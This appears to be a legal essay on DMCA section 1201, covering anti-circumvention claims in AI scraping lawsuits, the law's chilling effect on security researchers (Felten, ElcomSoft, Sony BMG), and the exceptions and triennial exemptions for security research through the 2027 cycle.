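The *Corley* court thought fair users had other options, since a critic could quote from the screenplay or point a camcorder at the screen. It wrote that fair use had never guaranteed copying by the user's "preferred technique". The court was answering a constitutional argument, and Corley himself was distributing a program, not reviewing films. Filming the screen also wouldn't help a researcher looking for flaws in a locked program, who needs the code.

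Outside the Second Circuit, fair use might still be a defence to a circumvention claim. Both *Chamberlain* and *MDY* left the question open, although the Copyright Office's view is that fair use does not excuse unauthorised access.

The uncertainty helps explain why plaintiffs have turned to section 1201 in disputes about scraping. McCarthy expects courts to find that many AI systems trained on large datasets make fair use of them, which would defeat an infringement claim but perhaps not a circumvention claim. He adds that plaintiffs hope to avoid having to register a copyright before suing.

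Smaller defendants face the same problem. In a January 2026 ruling, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi allowed a YouTube creator named Cordova to pursue a circumvention claim over clips downloaded for reaction videos, in which a person comments on someone else's footage. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes her finding that he had adequately alleged an access control. Even if the reaction videos are fair use, that may defeat only an infringement claim.

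### Who may sue

Section 1203 lets "any person injured" sue, whereas the Copyright Act lets the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right sue for ordinary infringement. The difference matters to websites because much of what they protect belongs to other people. Reddit's users write most of its posts, and Google's search pages show images that Google licenses from others.

Defendants argue that the phrase should be read narrowly. A plaintiff suing under a federal statute must fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects, and they argue that section 1201 protects the interests of copyright owners. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) argued that Reddit was outside that zone for content its users had written.

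The earlier appeal rulings offer some support for this. *Chamberlain* made ownership of a valid copyright the first thing a plaintiff must prove, and *MDY* described section 1201(a) as a right that Congress granted to copyright owners. But the plaintiffs in both cases were asserting copyright in their own software, so neither court had to decide whether anyone else could sue. Jenner & Block's *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach* notes that courts have long disagreed about who can sue.

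Both July rulings rejected the argument that only copyright owners can sue. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the words "any person injured" to hold that the zone of interests extends beyond owners and exclusive licensees. Engelmayer agreed, and added that Reddit's injuries were closely related to the DMCA's purpose of making digital networks safe places to distribute copyrighted material. According to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026), he wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that the DMCA was meant to promote.

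These are trial-court rulings on motions to dismiss, but they fit the statute's wording better than the argument the courts rejected. The merits can still depend on what copyright owners authorised. Google could sue over images it did not own, but it lost those claims because it had not alleged that the images' owners authorised its system.

### Whether anyone was harmed

A plaintiff who satisfies section 1203 must also satisfy Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to genuine disputes. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, and that a violation of a statute is not enough by itself. Lost money counts, and so does an intangible harm that closely resembles one courts have traditionally recognised.

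In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, urged defendants to use this rule against section 1201 claims. They used *MDY* against plaintiffs, arguing that if the right against circumvention is separate from traditional copyright, a person who merely gained access has caused no harm that courts have traditionally recognised.

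Their main precedent was *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, in which news publishers sued OpenAI over the data used to train ChatGPT. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing and did not let the publishers amend their complaint. That case involved section 1202, which protects information such as an author's name attached to a work, so it applies here only by analogy.

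Engelmayer found that Reddit had standing, and relied on injuries beyond the circumvention itself. Reddit owned the copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments that it had written itself, and he considered the injury to those copyrights close to infringement. He also accepted that scraping harmed Reddit's reputation by undermining its feature for deleting posts, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. The third injury was financial, because SerpApi's tool had allegedly removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence from Reddit, as other AI companies had done.

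Defendants can therefore still raise the objection against plaintiffs who cannot point to a licensing market or a similar loss. ByteDance (2026) raised both standing arguments in an April motion to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators, with a hearing set for 6 August.

The argument would be strongest in a suit against a person who decrypts her own disc to watch it. The *Corley* court observed that this use of DeCSS "creates no loss to movie producers", because the user has to buy the disc. A judge who applied *TransUnion* strictly might dismiss the studio's claim, and in such cases the constitutional rule would have much of the effect of requiring a link to infringement, even in the Ninth Circuit. The studio's best reply is probably an analogy to trespass, since the common law let landowners sue trespassers who did no damage, but here the defendant owns the disc.

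## What the law has done to security researchers

A security researcher who buys a home router and takes its software apart is in much the same position as the woman who decrypts her own film disc. Section 1201 can apply to the researcher even though she owns the router and does not want to sell copies of anything on it.

### How ordinary testing breaks a lock

Suppose she wants to find out whether a stranger could take over the router from the internet. Manufacturers often encrypt firmware, the software built into a device, so she may have to extract a key and decrypt the firmware before she can read it. Decrypting it is circumvention, and owning the router does not excuse her in the Second or Ninth Circuit. She may then want to run an altered copy to see how it behaves. Many devices accept only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature (code signing), so she has to disable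 that check. Other functions may require a login, which she has to try to bypass because an attacker would.

Code signing is the least likely of these to count as an access control. A signature check stops altered code from running but does not hide the original. Lexmark's printer check had the same weakness. The manufacturer has a better argument if the code stays unreadable until the researcher disables the check.

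Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, list section 1201 as a legal risk alongside the CFAA, copyright and contract law. Much of the research it affects infringes no copyright. Edward Felten, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Alex Halderman, a doctoral student there, made this point to the Copyright Office about copy-protected music CDs in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2005). They wrote that researchers studying the protection are likely to disable or remove some or all of it, but have no interest in the music and often need not copy it. The lack of infringement would be a strong defence under *Chamberlain* but not in the Ninth Circuit, where the researcher would need a statutory exception or a temporary exemption.

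Publishing the results can violate the tool ban. Researchers often demonstrate a flaw with a proof of concept, a short program that exploits it. If the flaw is in a lock, the program breaks the lock. Posting it is roughly what Corley did with DeCSS, and the exemptions granted every three years do not lift the tool ban. A paper without code is harder to classify. Describing a weakness is different from supplying a tool, but a precise enough description lets a competent programmer write one.

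The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives legal help to researchers in this position. According to EFF's *Coders' Rights Project*, vendors and government agencies have sent legal threats to stop people publishing details of vulnerabilities or proof-of-concept code.

### The paper on music watermarks

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry body, challenged the public to break technologies it was considering for protecting songs, including watermarks, which are signals hidden in a recording. Felten and a team of researchers broke the watermarking and wrote a paper explaining how. The Fourth International Information Hiding Workshop, due to meet in Pittsburgh in April 2001, accepted the paper after peer review.

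Matthew Oppenheim was the senior vice president for business and legal affairs at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), a founding member of SDMI. He wrote to Felten about the plan to release information on the technologies in the challenge, and also to officials at Princeton and the workshop's organiser, who worked for the Navy (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*). In a court brief that August, EFF (2001) said the industry had made the researchers, their institutions and the workshop choose between changing the paper drastically and facing a lawsuit.

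On 26 April Felten (2001) told the workshop that his team would not present the paper. He said that the RIAA, the SDMI Foundation and the company Verance had threatened to sue. Salon (2001) reported that Oppenheim issued a statement the same day saying SDMI had never intended to take legal action against Felten or his co-authors. He said it had written to Felten because of its obligation to the companies that had submitted their watermarks for testing.

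Those companies did face a risk, since a paper on how to remove a watermark is useful to pirates as well as scientists. But SDMI had invited the public to attack the watermarks, and it is hard to see why it would write to Felten's employer and his conference unless it meant him to fear a lawsuit. Felten had already withdrawn the paper by the time Oppenheim disavowed the threat.

Felten's team then sued, asking a federal court in New Jersey to declare their research lawful. By August another conference had accepted an improved version of the paper. The court dismissed the case in November 2001, after the RIAA said it did not intend to sue. The researchers decided not to appeal. According to *Felten v RIAA*, EFF's archive of the case, they cited assurances from the government and the recording industry that nobody would repeat the threats. The paper was delayed only briefly, but no court decided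 whether publishing it would have violated section 1201.

### A programmer's arrest and his employer's acquittal

While Felten's case was pending, the government brought one of the first criminal cases under the DMCA. On 16 July 2001 FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, at the Defcon security conference in Las Vegas. He was the lead engineer on the Advanced eBook Processor, a program that could defeat the copy protection on Adobe's electronic books. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold it.

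Adobe faced a public backlash and urged prosecutors not to pursue the case (Orlowski, 2002, *The Register*). Prosecutors let Sklyarov go in a deal that December but took ElcomSoft to trial. The company faced four charges over designing and marketing the software and one of conspiracy (Bowman, 2002, CNET). On 17 December 2002, a jury in San Jose acquitted it on every count.

An EFF lawyer said in a press release (EFF, 2002) that ElcomSoft's acquittal sent prosecutors "a strong message" about jailing toolmakers. But *ElcomSoft Found Not Guilty of Violating Digital Copyright Law*, in the law firm newsletter E-TIPS, reported that the jurors thought the product was illegal and acquitted the company because they believed it had not broken the law wilfully. The foreman said the jurors found the DMCA confusing, so they could easily believe that Russian executives had not fully understood it. *ElcomSoft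 gets off*, on the Linux news site LWN.net, warned that the verdict offered little to anyone else facing prosecution, since a jury's verdict sets little precedent.

That warning was right, because a company suing a researcher for damages does not have to prove wilfulness and so could win on the facts that the jury accepted. ElcomSoft was also selling a product for profit. An academic who publishes a paper for free is much less likely to be prosecuted, though she is just as exposed to a civil suit.

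### Sony BMG's hidden software

In 2003, SunnComm threatened Halderman with legal action after he published a paper on MediaMax, its system for protecting music CDs. The company publicly withdrew the threat after heavy criticism.

Two years later he and Felten were studying another such system, XCP, which the record company Sony BMG had put on several million CDs. When a buyer put one of these discs into a Windows computer, software on the disc could start automatically and restrict what the CD drive could do. XCP included a rootkit, a tool that hides files and running programs from the computer's user. The rootkit hid the copy protection, but malicious software could also use it to hide.

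Mark Russinovich, a software engineer, revealed the rootkit in a blog post in October 2005, and within days attackers were spreading malicious code that exploited it. Halderman and Felten had known of problems with XCP for almost a month before his post. They told the Copyright Office that they had delayed disclosing them to consult lawyers about their legal position, which left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary.

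Sony BMG took nearly a month after learning of the danger to release an uninstaller. The uninstaller had a worse flaw that let any web page a user visited secretly run code on the computer. The company then recalled the discs and promised not to bring DMCA claims against people doing legitimate research on its copy protection.

The evidence for the delay comes from the researchers themselves, who had reason to emphasise the law's effect because they were asking the Copyright Office for an exemption. But they are unlikely to have invented the delay, since it meant admitting that they had stayed silent about a danger to the public. Sony BMG's promise also suggests that it thought it had legal claims to give up.

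Felten and Halderman might well have won if the company had sued. The protection depended on a Windows feature that users could turn off, and the two noted that no court had decided whether systems of this kind effectively controlled access. A judge who followed the reasoning in Lexmark's case could have found that the discs left another route of access open. But each had already received a threat over a published or planned paper, and neither could be sure how a judge would rule, which can delay research even if it turns out to be lawful.

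### What surveys have found

Opponents of reform called all this anecdotal. In 2014 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, told the Copyright Office that supporters of an exemption for security research had offered very little evidence that the ban was deterring researchers from good-faith testing. It added that almost all software companies already had processes for working with independent researchers. Two groups of researchers later collected data on these points.

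In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil-liberties groups to discuss how people report software flaws. One of their working groups ran two online surveys and published the results in 2016 in *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. The surveys received 414 responses from researchers, just over half of them in the United States, and 285 from technology companies and operators. Sixty per cent of the researchers said that fear of legal threats made them hesitate to report a flaw.

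Only 4 per cent, however, said they typically kept flaws to themselves, and 92 per cent typically reported them to the vendor or through a third party. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier as such, but might change how researchers chose to disclose. It also warned that it had recruited through press coverage, social media and personal contacts, and so had probably reached people who already had experience of disclosure. The question did not mention the DMCA, and because it covered only the reporting of flaws already found, it could not measure how many people had decided not to look for them.

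Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) addressed that question more directly in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, using a survey and an experiment. They invited 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed the survey. The invitation described a study of the challenges researchers faced and did not mention the law. Respondents rated five possible reasons for not studying a target. One was legal, and the others included a lack of data or computing power. These choices made the survey less likely to attract only people with legal grievances or to prompt complaints about the law.

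Over 38 per cent of the 110 respondents agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, while 40 respondents strongly disagreed. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with other reasons for avoiding a target. About half had feared legal action at some point, and roughly a quarter of all respondents said this fear had stopped or changed a project. One wrote of having "sat on a vuln for a decade" without disclosing the vulnerability, and another had destroyed their notes.

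Of the 110 respondents, 24 (22 per cent) had received a legal threat, and two had been defendants in court. Half of those threatened strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, while seven strongly disagreed.

For the experiment, four established researchers, two academics and two independents, asked 75 consumer technology companies for permission to test a product. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, 39 never replied, and the rest gave no clear answer. Among the 53 companies the team could properly compare, academics received permission from 13 of 33 and independents from 2 of 20. Only two of the fifteen companies that agreed set no conditions, and four companies wanted editorial control over what the researchers published. About half of the requests mentioned section 1201, but mentioning it made no statistically significant difference to the answers. One company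 cited the Act in its refusal, declining to "waive the rights afforded to Company under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act".

This casts doubt on BSA's claim about the industry's processes, but less than the totals alone would. A company that ignores an email from a stranger may never have thought of suing, and a published policy for reporting flaws is not written permission to break a lock. A better reply to BSA is a HackerOne figure, cited by NTIA's working group, that 94 per cent of the 2,000 large companies on a *Forbes* list had no established channel for receiving reports from outsiders. HackerOne sells such channels and runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, and the figure dates from about 2015, so it may overstate the problem today.

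### Threats in 2025 and 2026

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risk, and eight professionals who support researchers in trouble. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security research. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Some had abandoned projects, withdrawn talks or left an area of research.

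Some researchers had also kept flaws secret because they were afraid to report them. Three said that people had offered them large sums for the flaws and for their silence. This is worse than a delayed paper, because a private collection of working attacks is worth stealing and companies cannot fix flaws they don't know about.

In interviews for *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), people chosen for their legal troubles mentioned contract law most, by a wide margin, because many products' terms forbid independent testing. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third. Because of how participants were chosen, the interviews cannot show how common such troubles are, and Pisaniello, Park and Thomas say that their data do not support quantitative comparisons.

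*Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, gives more recent numbers, with similar limits. It ran from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, and one of its two authors, both journalists, had received a legal threat letter before it closed. Fifty-two per cent of the researchers had received at least one legal threat during their careers. Of the people who had received a threat, 63 per cent did not retract or change their work, but some who did said that their employer had made the decision.

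Across the whole sample, 44 per cent said that fear of threats, including those from criminals as well as lawyers, had affected their work. The authors recruited through their own websites and social media, and expected people who had been threatened to be more willing to respond. They did not ask which law each threat was based on, so the survey does not show how often companies now threaten researchers under section 1201.

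### Few lawsuits and much published research

Defenders of the ban can point out that lawsuits against researchers are rare. Two of the 110 people in the 2017 survey had been defendants. In the 2026 survey, 8 per cent of those who had faced a legal threat said a lawsuit had followed. The RIAA and SunnComm both backed down when their threats became public, and a lawyer told Park and Thomas that vendors often dropped the matter as soon as a client had legal representation.

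This is good evidence that researchers seldom end up in court, but it is little evidence of whether they change their plans. Felten withdrew his paper because of a threat alone, and he and Halderman waited in 2005 because they might have faced a claim. If a company's letter has already made a researcher back down, the company has no reason to sue. The evidence is also less reassuring for people without a university or an employer behind them, who may have to pay for a lawyer themselves.

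The amount of published security research is a stronger point. Conferences and journals are full of newly reported flaws, so the ban has not closed the field. But published work doesn't include the projects that researchers abandoned, and much of it concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read without breaking a digital lock. For example, Anthropic, an AI company, reported using its models to find 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. A better test would compare research on locked and unlocked products, or research before and after the Copyright Office first exempted security testing. None of these studies made either comparison.

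It is also hard to separate section 1201 from the other laws that worry researchers. Nearly all the survey questions concerned legal action in general, and the interviews suggest that contract terms are the more common concern. Narrowing the ban may therefore leave much of the fear in place. The ban still adds to the legal risk, because it lets a company seek statutory damages even from a researcher who never agreed to any terms. But the evidence that legal risk discourages some security research is considerably better than the evidence for how much of this is due to section 1201.

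Copyright owners also argue that the existing exceptions are enough for researchers acting in good faith. When BSA made its case in 2014, researchers had the exceptions Congress had written for encryption research and security testing, but not the broader exemption the Copyright Office has since granted. The NTIA survey and the 2017 study date from around the time that exemption was introduced, so they are a poor guide to how researchers feel now. The people Park and Thomas interviewed had more experience of the exemption, and said it did not always settle their concerns.

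## The exceptions and exemptions for security research

Congress anticipated part of the researchers' problem when it passed section 1201 in 1998. The law included permanent exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, each of which allows some toolmaking. But independent researchers often cannot meet the conditions of these exceptions, or cannot be sure that they do. Many therefore rely on a temporary exemption from the act ban, which the Librarian of Congress has to grant again every three years.

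### Three permanent exceptions

Section 1201(f) allows reverse engineering for compatibility. A person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a program may bypass an access control on part of it, but only to learn what a separate, independently created program needs in order to work with it. The information must not already have been readily available to her, and her analysis must not infringe copyright. A programmer writing her own app for a smart thermostat could use this exception to learn how the thermostat exchanges messages. Someone who only wants to know whether a stranger could take over the thermostat could not use it, because looking for flaws is a different purpose.

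The exception in section 1201(f) lifts both halves of the tool ban for tools that compatibility requires, and people may share those tools and what they learn solely for compatibility. According to Project DISCO's *Interoperability and the Copyright Office's Section 1201 Report*, the Copyright Office had asserted in its rulemakings that consumers could not rely on the exception when they circumvented a lock to make two programs work together. The Office corrected this in a 2017 study of the law.

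Section 1201(g) covers encryption research. In an early report to Congress, the U.S. Copyright Office recalled that legislators had feared the ban would chill research into flaws in the systems that guard copyrighted works. A researcher has to meet four conditions:

- She lawfully obtained the encrypted copy of a published work.
- The research requires the circumvention.
- She made a good-faith effort to get authorisation beforehand.
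- Her act does not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the CFAA.

A court must also consider how the researcher shared her findings, whether she studies, works, or has training or experience in the field, and whether and when she told the copyright owner about them.

The researcher only has to ask for authorisation, so a refusal does not disqualify her. But asking warns the company before she starts, and it may achieve little, since most of the companies in the 2017 experiment never replied. The condition on subject matter is narrower, because the research must concern flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works. For most security researchers, the encryption is only an obstacle to reaching what they want to test. A person who decrypts a router's firmware to look for a badly written login routine is not studying encryption. Felten's work on music watermarks was probably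 outside the exception too, because the statute defines encryption technology as scrambling and descrambling information, which a watermark does not do.

Section 1201(j) covers security testing. It applies to "accessing a computer, computer system, or computer network" solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, with the authorisation of the owner or operator. The testing must not infringe copyright or break any other law. Courts must consider whether the tester used the results solely to promote the owner's or operator's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether she handled them without facilitating infringement or other lawbreaking.

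These conditions suit a consultant whom a bank has hired to attack its own network. A researcher who wants to test a hospital's scanner or a company's server needs permission from the hospital or the company, and may well not get it. It is less clear whether someone who has bought the device can authorise herself as its owner, because permission to access a computer may not include permission to break the lock on a program inside it. *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017), from the security company Rapid7, took the cautious view and described the exception as limited because researchers still had to obtain authorisation to circumvent. Publishing a flaw to warn the public also fits poorly with a factor about helping the owner or telling the developer.

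Section 1201(j) allows people to develop and distribute tools for the sole purpose of security testing, "provided such technological means does not otherwise violate" the ban on tools for circumventing access controls. The condition is oddly circular, because a tool that doesn't violate the ban doesn't need the clause. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress consider easing the section's authorisation requirement, as Techdirt's *Copyright Office Realizes The DMCA Fucks With Security Research* reported, but the statute's wording has not changed.

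### How the triennial rulemaking works

Congress also created a procedure for lawful uses that the permanent exceptions don't cover. The Librarian of Congress can suspend the ban on the act of circumvention for particular classes of works. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is hindering noninfringing uses of those works, or is likely to in the next three years.

Section 1201(a)(1)(C) requires the Librarian to examine the availability of copyrighted works, both in general and for nonprofit archives, preservation and education; the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research; and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works. The Librarian can also consider other factors.

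The U.S. Copyright Office's notice *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) opened the current round and sets out the steps.

1. **Petition.** Members of the public ask the Office to renew an existing exemption exactly as it stands, or to create or widen one. Opponents can then object to the renewals.
2. **Proposed rule.** The Office says which renewals the Register of Copyrights, its head, intends to recommend. It groups the other requests into classes.
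3. **Proof.** Supporters of a new or wider exemption file their whole case. They need evidence that the use is lawful and that the ban prevents it or probably will.
4. **Opposition and reply.** Copyright owners and manufacturers file their evidence, and supporters answer without raising new issues.
5. **Hearings and recommendation.** The Office holds hearings on whatever remains unclear. The Register consults NTIA and sends the Librarian a written recommendation with proposed wording.
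6. **Rule.** The Librarian considers the recommendation and adopts the final exemptions.
7. **Expiry.** The exemptions last three years. Then the process starts again.

An exemption lapses if nobody asks to renew it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation in the last round, noted that no one had petitioned to renew an exemption that let players with physical disabilities bypass locks in video games to use alternative controls. The Register therefore did not recommend renewing it.

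That round took sixteen months, from June 2023 to October 2024. The Office received about 50 submissions on its proposed rule and held three days of hearings, at which 41 people spoke for 19 groups. The Register recommended more than two dozen exemptions in 2024, whereas the first round, in 2000, had produced two.

She also stressed that refusing an exemption was not a judgment on whether the activity was worthwhile. Supporters have to satisfy a legal test, so a proposed exemption can fail because there was too little evidence, or because something other than the ban on the act of circumvention is stopping the research.

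### The exemption from 2015 to 2024

The first general exemption for security research came in 2015, after a petition from a group of academics that included the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin. It covered only certain kinds of device, including voting machines and, according to CyberScoop, cars, smart TVs and medical devices. Researchers had to work in a "controlled" environment and break no other law. Most of the exemption was delayed for a year and took effect in October 2016. SC Magazine reported then that researchers could reverse engineer products to look for flaws, provided they acted in good faith.

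In 2018, on the recommendation of the U.S. Copyright Office (2018), the Librarian dropped the list of devices, so the exemption covered any lawfully acquired machine with a program on it. The new rule also let researchers test other people's systems with the permission of the owner or operator. The Librarian also removed the word "controlled", which helped researchers studying things that do not fit in a laboratory, such as the equipment in a large building. Rapid7 welcomed the result in *Expanded Protections for Security Researchers Under DMCA Sec. 1201* (2018) but thought the exemption could still be better.

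Until the 2021 round, a researcher who violated any other applicable law also lost the exemption, so a company with a claim under the CFAA could add one under section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) replaced that condition with a warning that qualifying research may still "incur liability under other applicable laws". A researcher who breaks another law no longer loses the exemption for that reason.

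In 2024 the Librarian renewed the exemption without changing it, and refused a separate one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The exemption now covers a much wider range of machines than it did in 2015, and it no longer requires researchers to comply with every other law. The requirement concerning the researcher's purpose has not changed.

### Testing a smart lock

Suppose a researcher buys a smart lock, which opens a front door when its owner taps a phone. She copies the firmware from the lock's memory chip, finds that the maker has encrypted it, works out the key and decrypts it. The code shows that the lock will accept an old unlocking message if somebody records it and plays it back. A burglar with a cheap radio could use this flaw, and she wants to publish her finding.

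The permanent exceptions give her little protection. She is not writing a compatible program, so section 1201(f) does not apply. The flaw is in how the lock handles radio messages, not in the encryption of its firmware, so section 1201(g) probably does not apply either. She could argue under section 1201(j) that she, as the lock's owner, authorised the test, but that reading is uncertain.

The temporary exemption fits much better. Its current wording is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, and she has to meet every condition in it.

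| Condition | How it applies to the smart lock |
|---|---|
| The lock protects a computer program | The firmware is one. |
| She lawfully acquired the device, or the owner or operator of the system authorised her work | She bought it. If she wants to test the maker's servers, she needs the maker's permission. |
| She circumvents solely for good-faith security research | She is looking for flaws. She would fail if she also wanted the code for a rival product. |
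| She works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public | She tests the lock on her workbench. Trying the attack on a neighbour's door would fail. |
| She uses what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of such devices or their users | Warning the maker and the public qualifies. Selling the flaw to burglars does not. |
| She does not use or keep what she learns in a way that facilitates copyright infringement | She does not post the decrypted firmware, and she stores her copy securely. |
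| Her use of the program is noninfringing | She copied the firmware to study it, which is probably fair use. |

The wording requires her to circumvent "solely" for security research, but she need only use the results "primarily" to promote security. That leaves her some room to gain from the work afterwards, for instance by giving a talk or accepting a reward from the maker. Selling the flaw to a broker who will keep it secret is harder to defend, because it would not make the owners of the locks any safer.

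The exemption does not require her to tell the maker or wait before she publishes. But giving the maker a few months' notice would be good evidence that she meant to make the locks safer, particularly if the maker could fix them with an update.

Suppose, too, that the maker's terms forbid reverse engineering and that she accepted them when she installed the app. She can still rely on the exemption, but the maker can sue her for breach of contract. If she tests the maker's servers without permission, she loses the exemption for that part of the work and may also violate the CFAA. These risks help explain why the exemption did not always reassure the people Park and Thomas interviewed.

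### What she can publish

The exemption's main limit is that the tool ban still applies. Under section 1201(a)(1)(E), in the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, no one can use a temporary exemption as a defence to a claim under any other provision. Congress gave the Librarian no power to exempt tools.

The researcher needed a program to decrypt the firmware. The maker could argue that she broke the tool ban by writing it, and would have a much stronger argument if she published it. Section 1201(g), which covers encryption research, lets a researcher share the tools she has written with colleagues on the same project and with another person who wants to verify the work. The temporary exemption has no such provision, so a colleague who wants to check her findings on the smart lock may have to write the decryption program again.

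Publishing the flaw in words is much safer than publishing the decryption program or the key. The researcher may also want to release a program that replays the unlocking message, to prove that the attack works. Under the reasoning of the Lexmark and Chamberlain cases, that program is probably not a circumvention tool, because it opens a door rather than a copyrighted work. A universal garage remote is not one for much the same reason. Perversely, she runs less risk under section 1201 by releasing the program a burglar would want than by releasing the decryption program another researcher needs to examine the code.

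### The 2027 cycle

The tenth round will decide which exemptions apply from October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions for renewal. On 28 October 2026, it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

Security research is therefore among the exemptions she intends to renew. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists it among the exemptions up for renewal, and *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's account of the notice, mentions it by name. The Librarian still has to adopt the renewal, and the 2024 version remains in force until then.

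| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | The Office opens the round and asks for petitions |
| 24 August 2026 | Deadline for petitions |
| 28 September 2026 | Deadline for comments on renewals |
| 28 October 2026 | The Office announces the intended renewals |
| 7 December 2026 | Deadline for evidence supporting new, wider or contested exemptions |
| 22 February 2027 | Deadline for opponents' evidence |
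| 22 March 2027 | Deadline for replies |
| Spring 2027 | Public hearings |
| October 2027 | Renewed exemptions begin |
| October 2030 | Renewed exemptions expire |

The remaining comment rounds concern ten classes of new, wider or contested exemptions. Security researchers do not have to file anything more to keep their current exemption.

Two of the petitions, both titled *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, show why researchers wanted the exemption renewed. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) declared that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting software during the past three years. They also said the organisers of the Voting Village, an annual event at the Defcon security conference where participants look for flaws in voting machines, would continue it if the Librarian renewed the exemption. Specter (2026), a computer scientist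 at Georgia Tech who studies voting machines, phones and home routers, argued that the exemption helps keep such threats from deterring researchers.

These are sworn statements by people who want the exemption, so they are better evidence that researchers use it than of what would happen without it. They also show that an exemption does not prevent all threats, since those to Blaze and Bellovin came while the present one was in force.

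### Whether the process is worth its cost

Critics of the rulemaking object that people must work very hard to get permission for things that copyright law already allows. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg (2026), who directs a law and policy centre at New York University, counted 96 organisations, companies and individuals who took part in the 2024 round. Together they filed more than 1,000 pages of petitions and comments. Weinberg estimated that each round takes thousands of hours of work, but he could not be more exact because law school clinics and advocacy groups do not keep strict records of their time.

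Most of the participants were nonprofit groups, academics and individuals with no financial stake in the result, often with free help from a law school clinic. Trade associations made up most of the opposition. The Office can gather evidence itself but does not, so a request can fail because its supporter runs out of time or interest. In 2021 a company called FloSports asked for an exemption for recording livestreamed sports events but did not take part in the later comment round. The Free Software Foundation filed a comment in support, but the Office found the proposal "insufficiently clear" and did not investigate further.

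Weinberg weighed these drawbacks against how copyright owners use the act ban. He found 34 lawsuits with a claim under the ban in the period he studied, and thought only 12 were reasonably connected to its purpose. The engineering software company Dassault Systèmes filed about half of those 12. All 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement, so the plaintiffs could have sued without the act ban.

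The number of lawsuits is a weaker measure of the ban's value than it looks. A copyright owner could reply that there are few lawsuits because the ban deters people, and the count cannot show whether that is true. Weinberg's count also stops in October 2024, before most of the suits over scraping were filed. The ban's costs are easier to establish than its benefits, and they fall largely on people who gain nothing financially from the exemptions they win.

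The U.S. Copyright Office has made exemptions easier to renew. After its 2017 study, it decided that evidence from an earlier round could support a renewal if it was still reliable, and it introduced a streamlined procedure. A petitioner fills in a form, explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption, and swears that nothing material has changed. The Office then recommends renewal unless it receives "meaningful opposition", which means evidence, rather than speculation, of a new legal or factual development that makes the old record unreliable. In the first round under this procedure, the Office reported 39 renewal petitions and one comment opposing a petition.

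Weinberg has benefited from the procedure himself. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg (2026) recounted petitioning in August 2026 to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' printing materials. Nobody opposed the petition, and by the end of October the Office had announced that it intended to renew the exemption.

But new exemptions still need the full process, and Weinberg points out that many of today's easy renewals rest on work that supporters did over several earlier rounds, against opposition. Opponents can also force an old exemption back into the full process. In the current round, according to Gayed, the trade association AdvaMed, the manufacturer Philips and a group of entertainment trade associations opposed renewing the exemption for repairing medical devices, and AdvaMed filed sworn declarations from device executives. The Office decided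 that the new evidence might make the existing record unreliable, so supporters must now prove their case again. Eight weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected an industry challenge to the same exemption, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reported.

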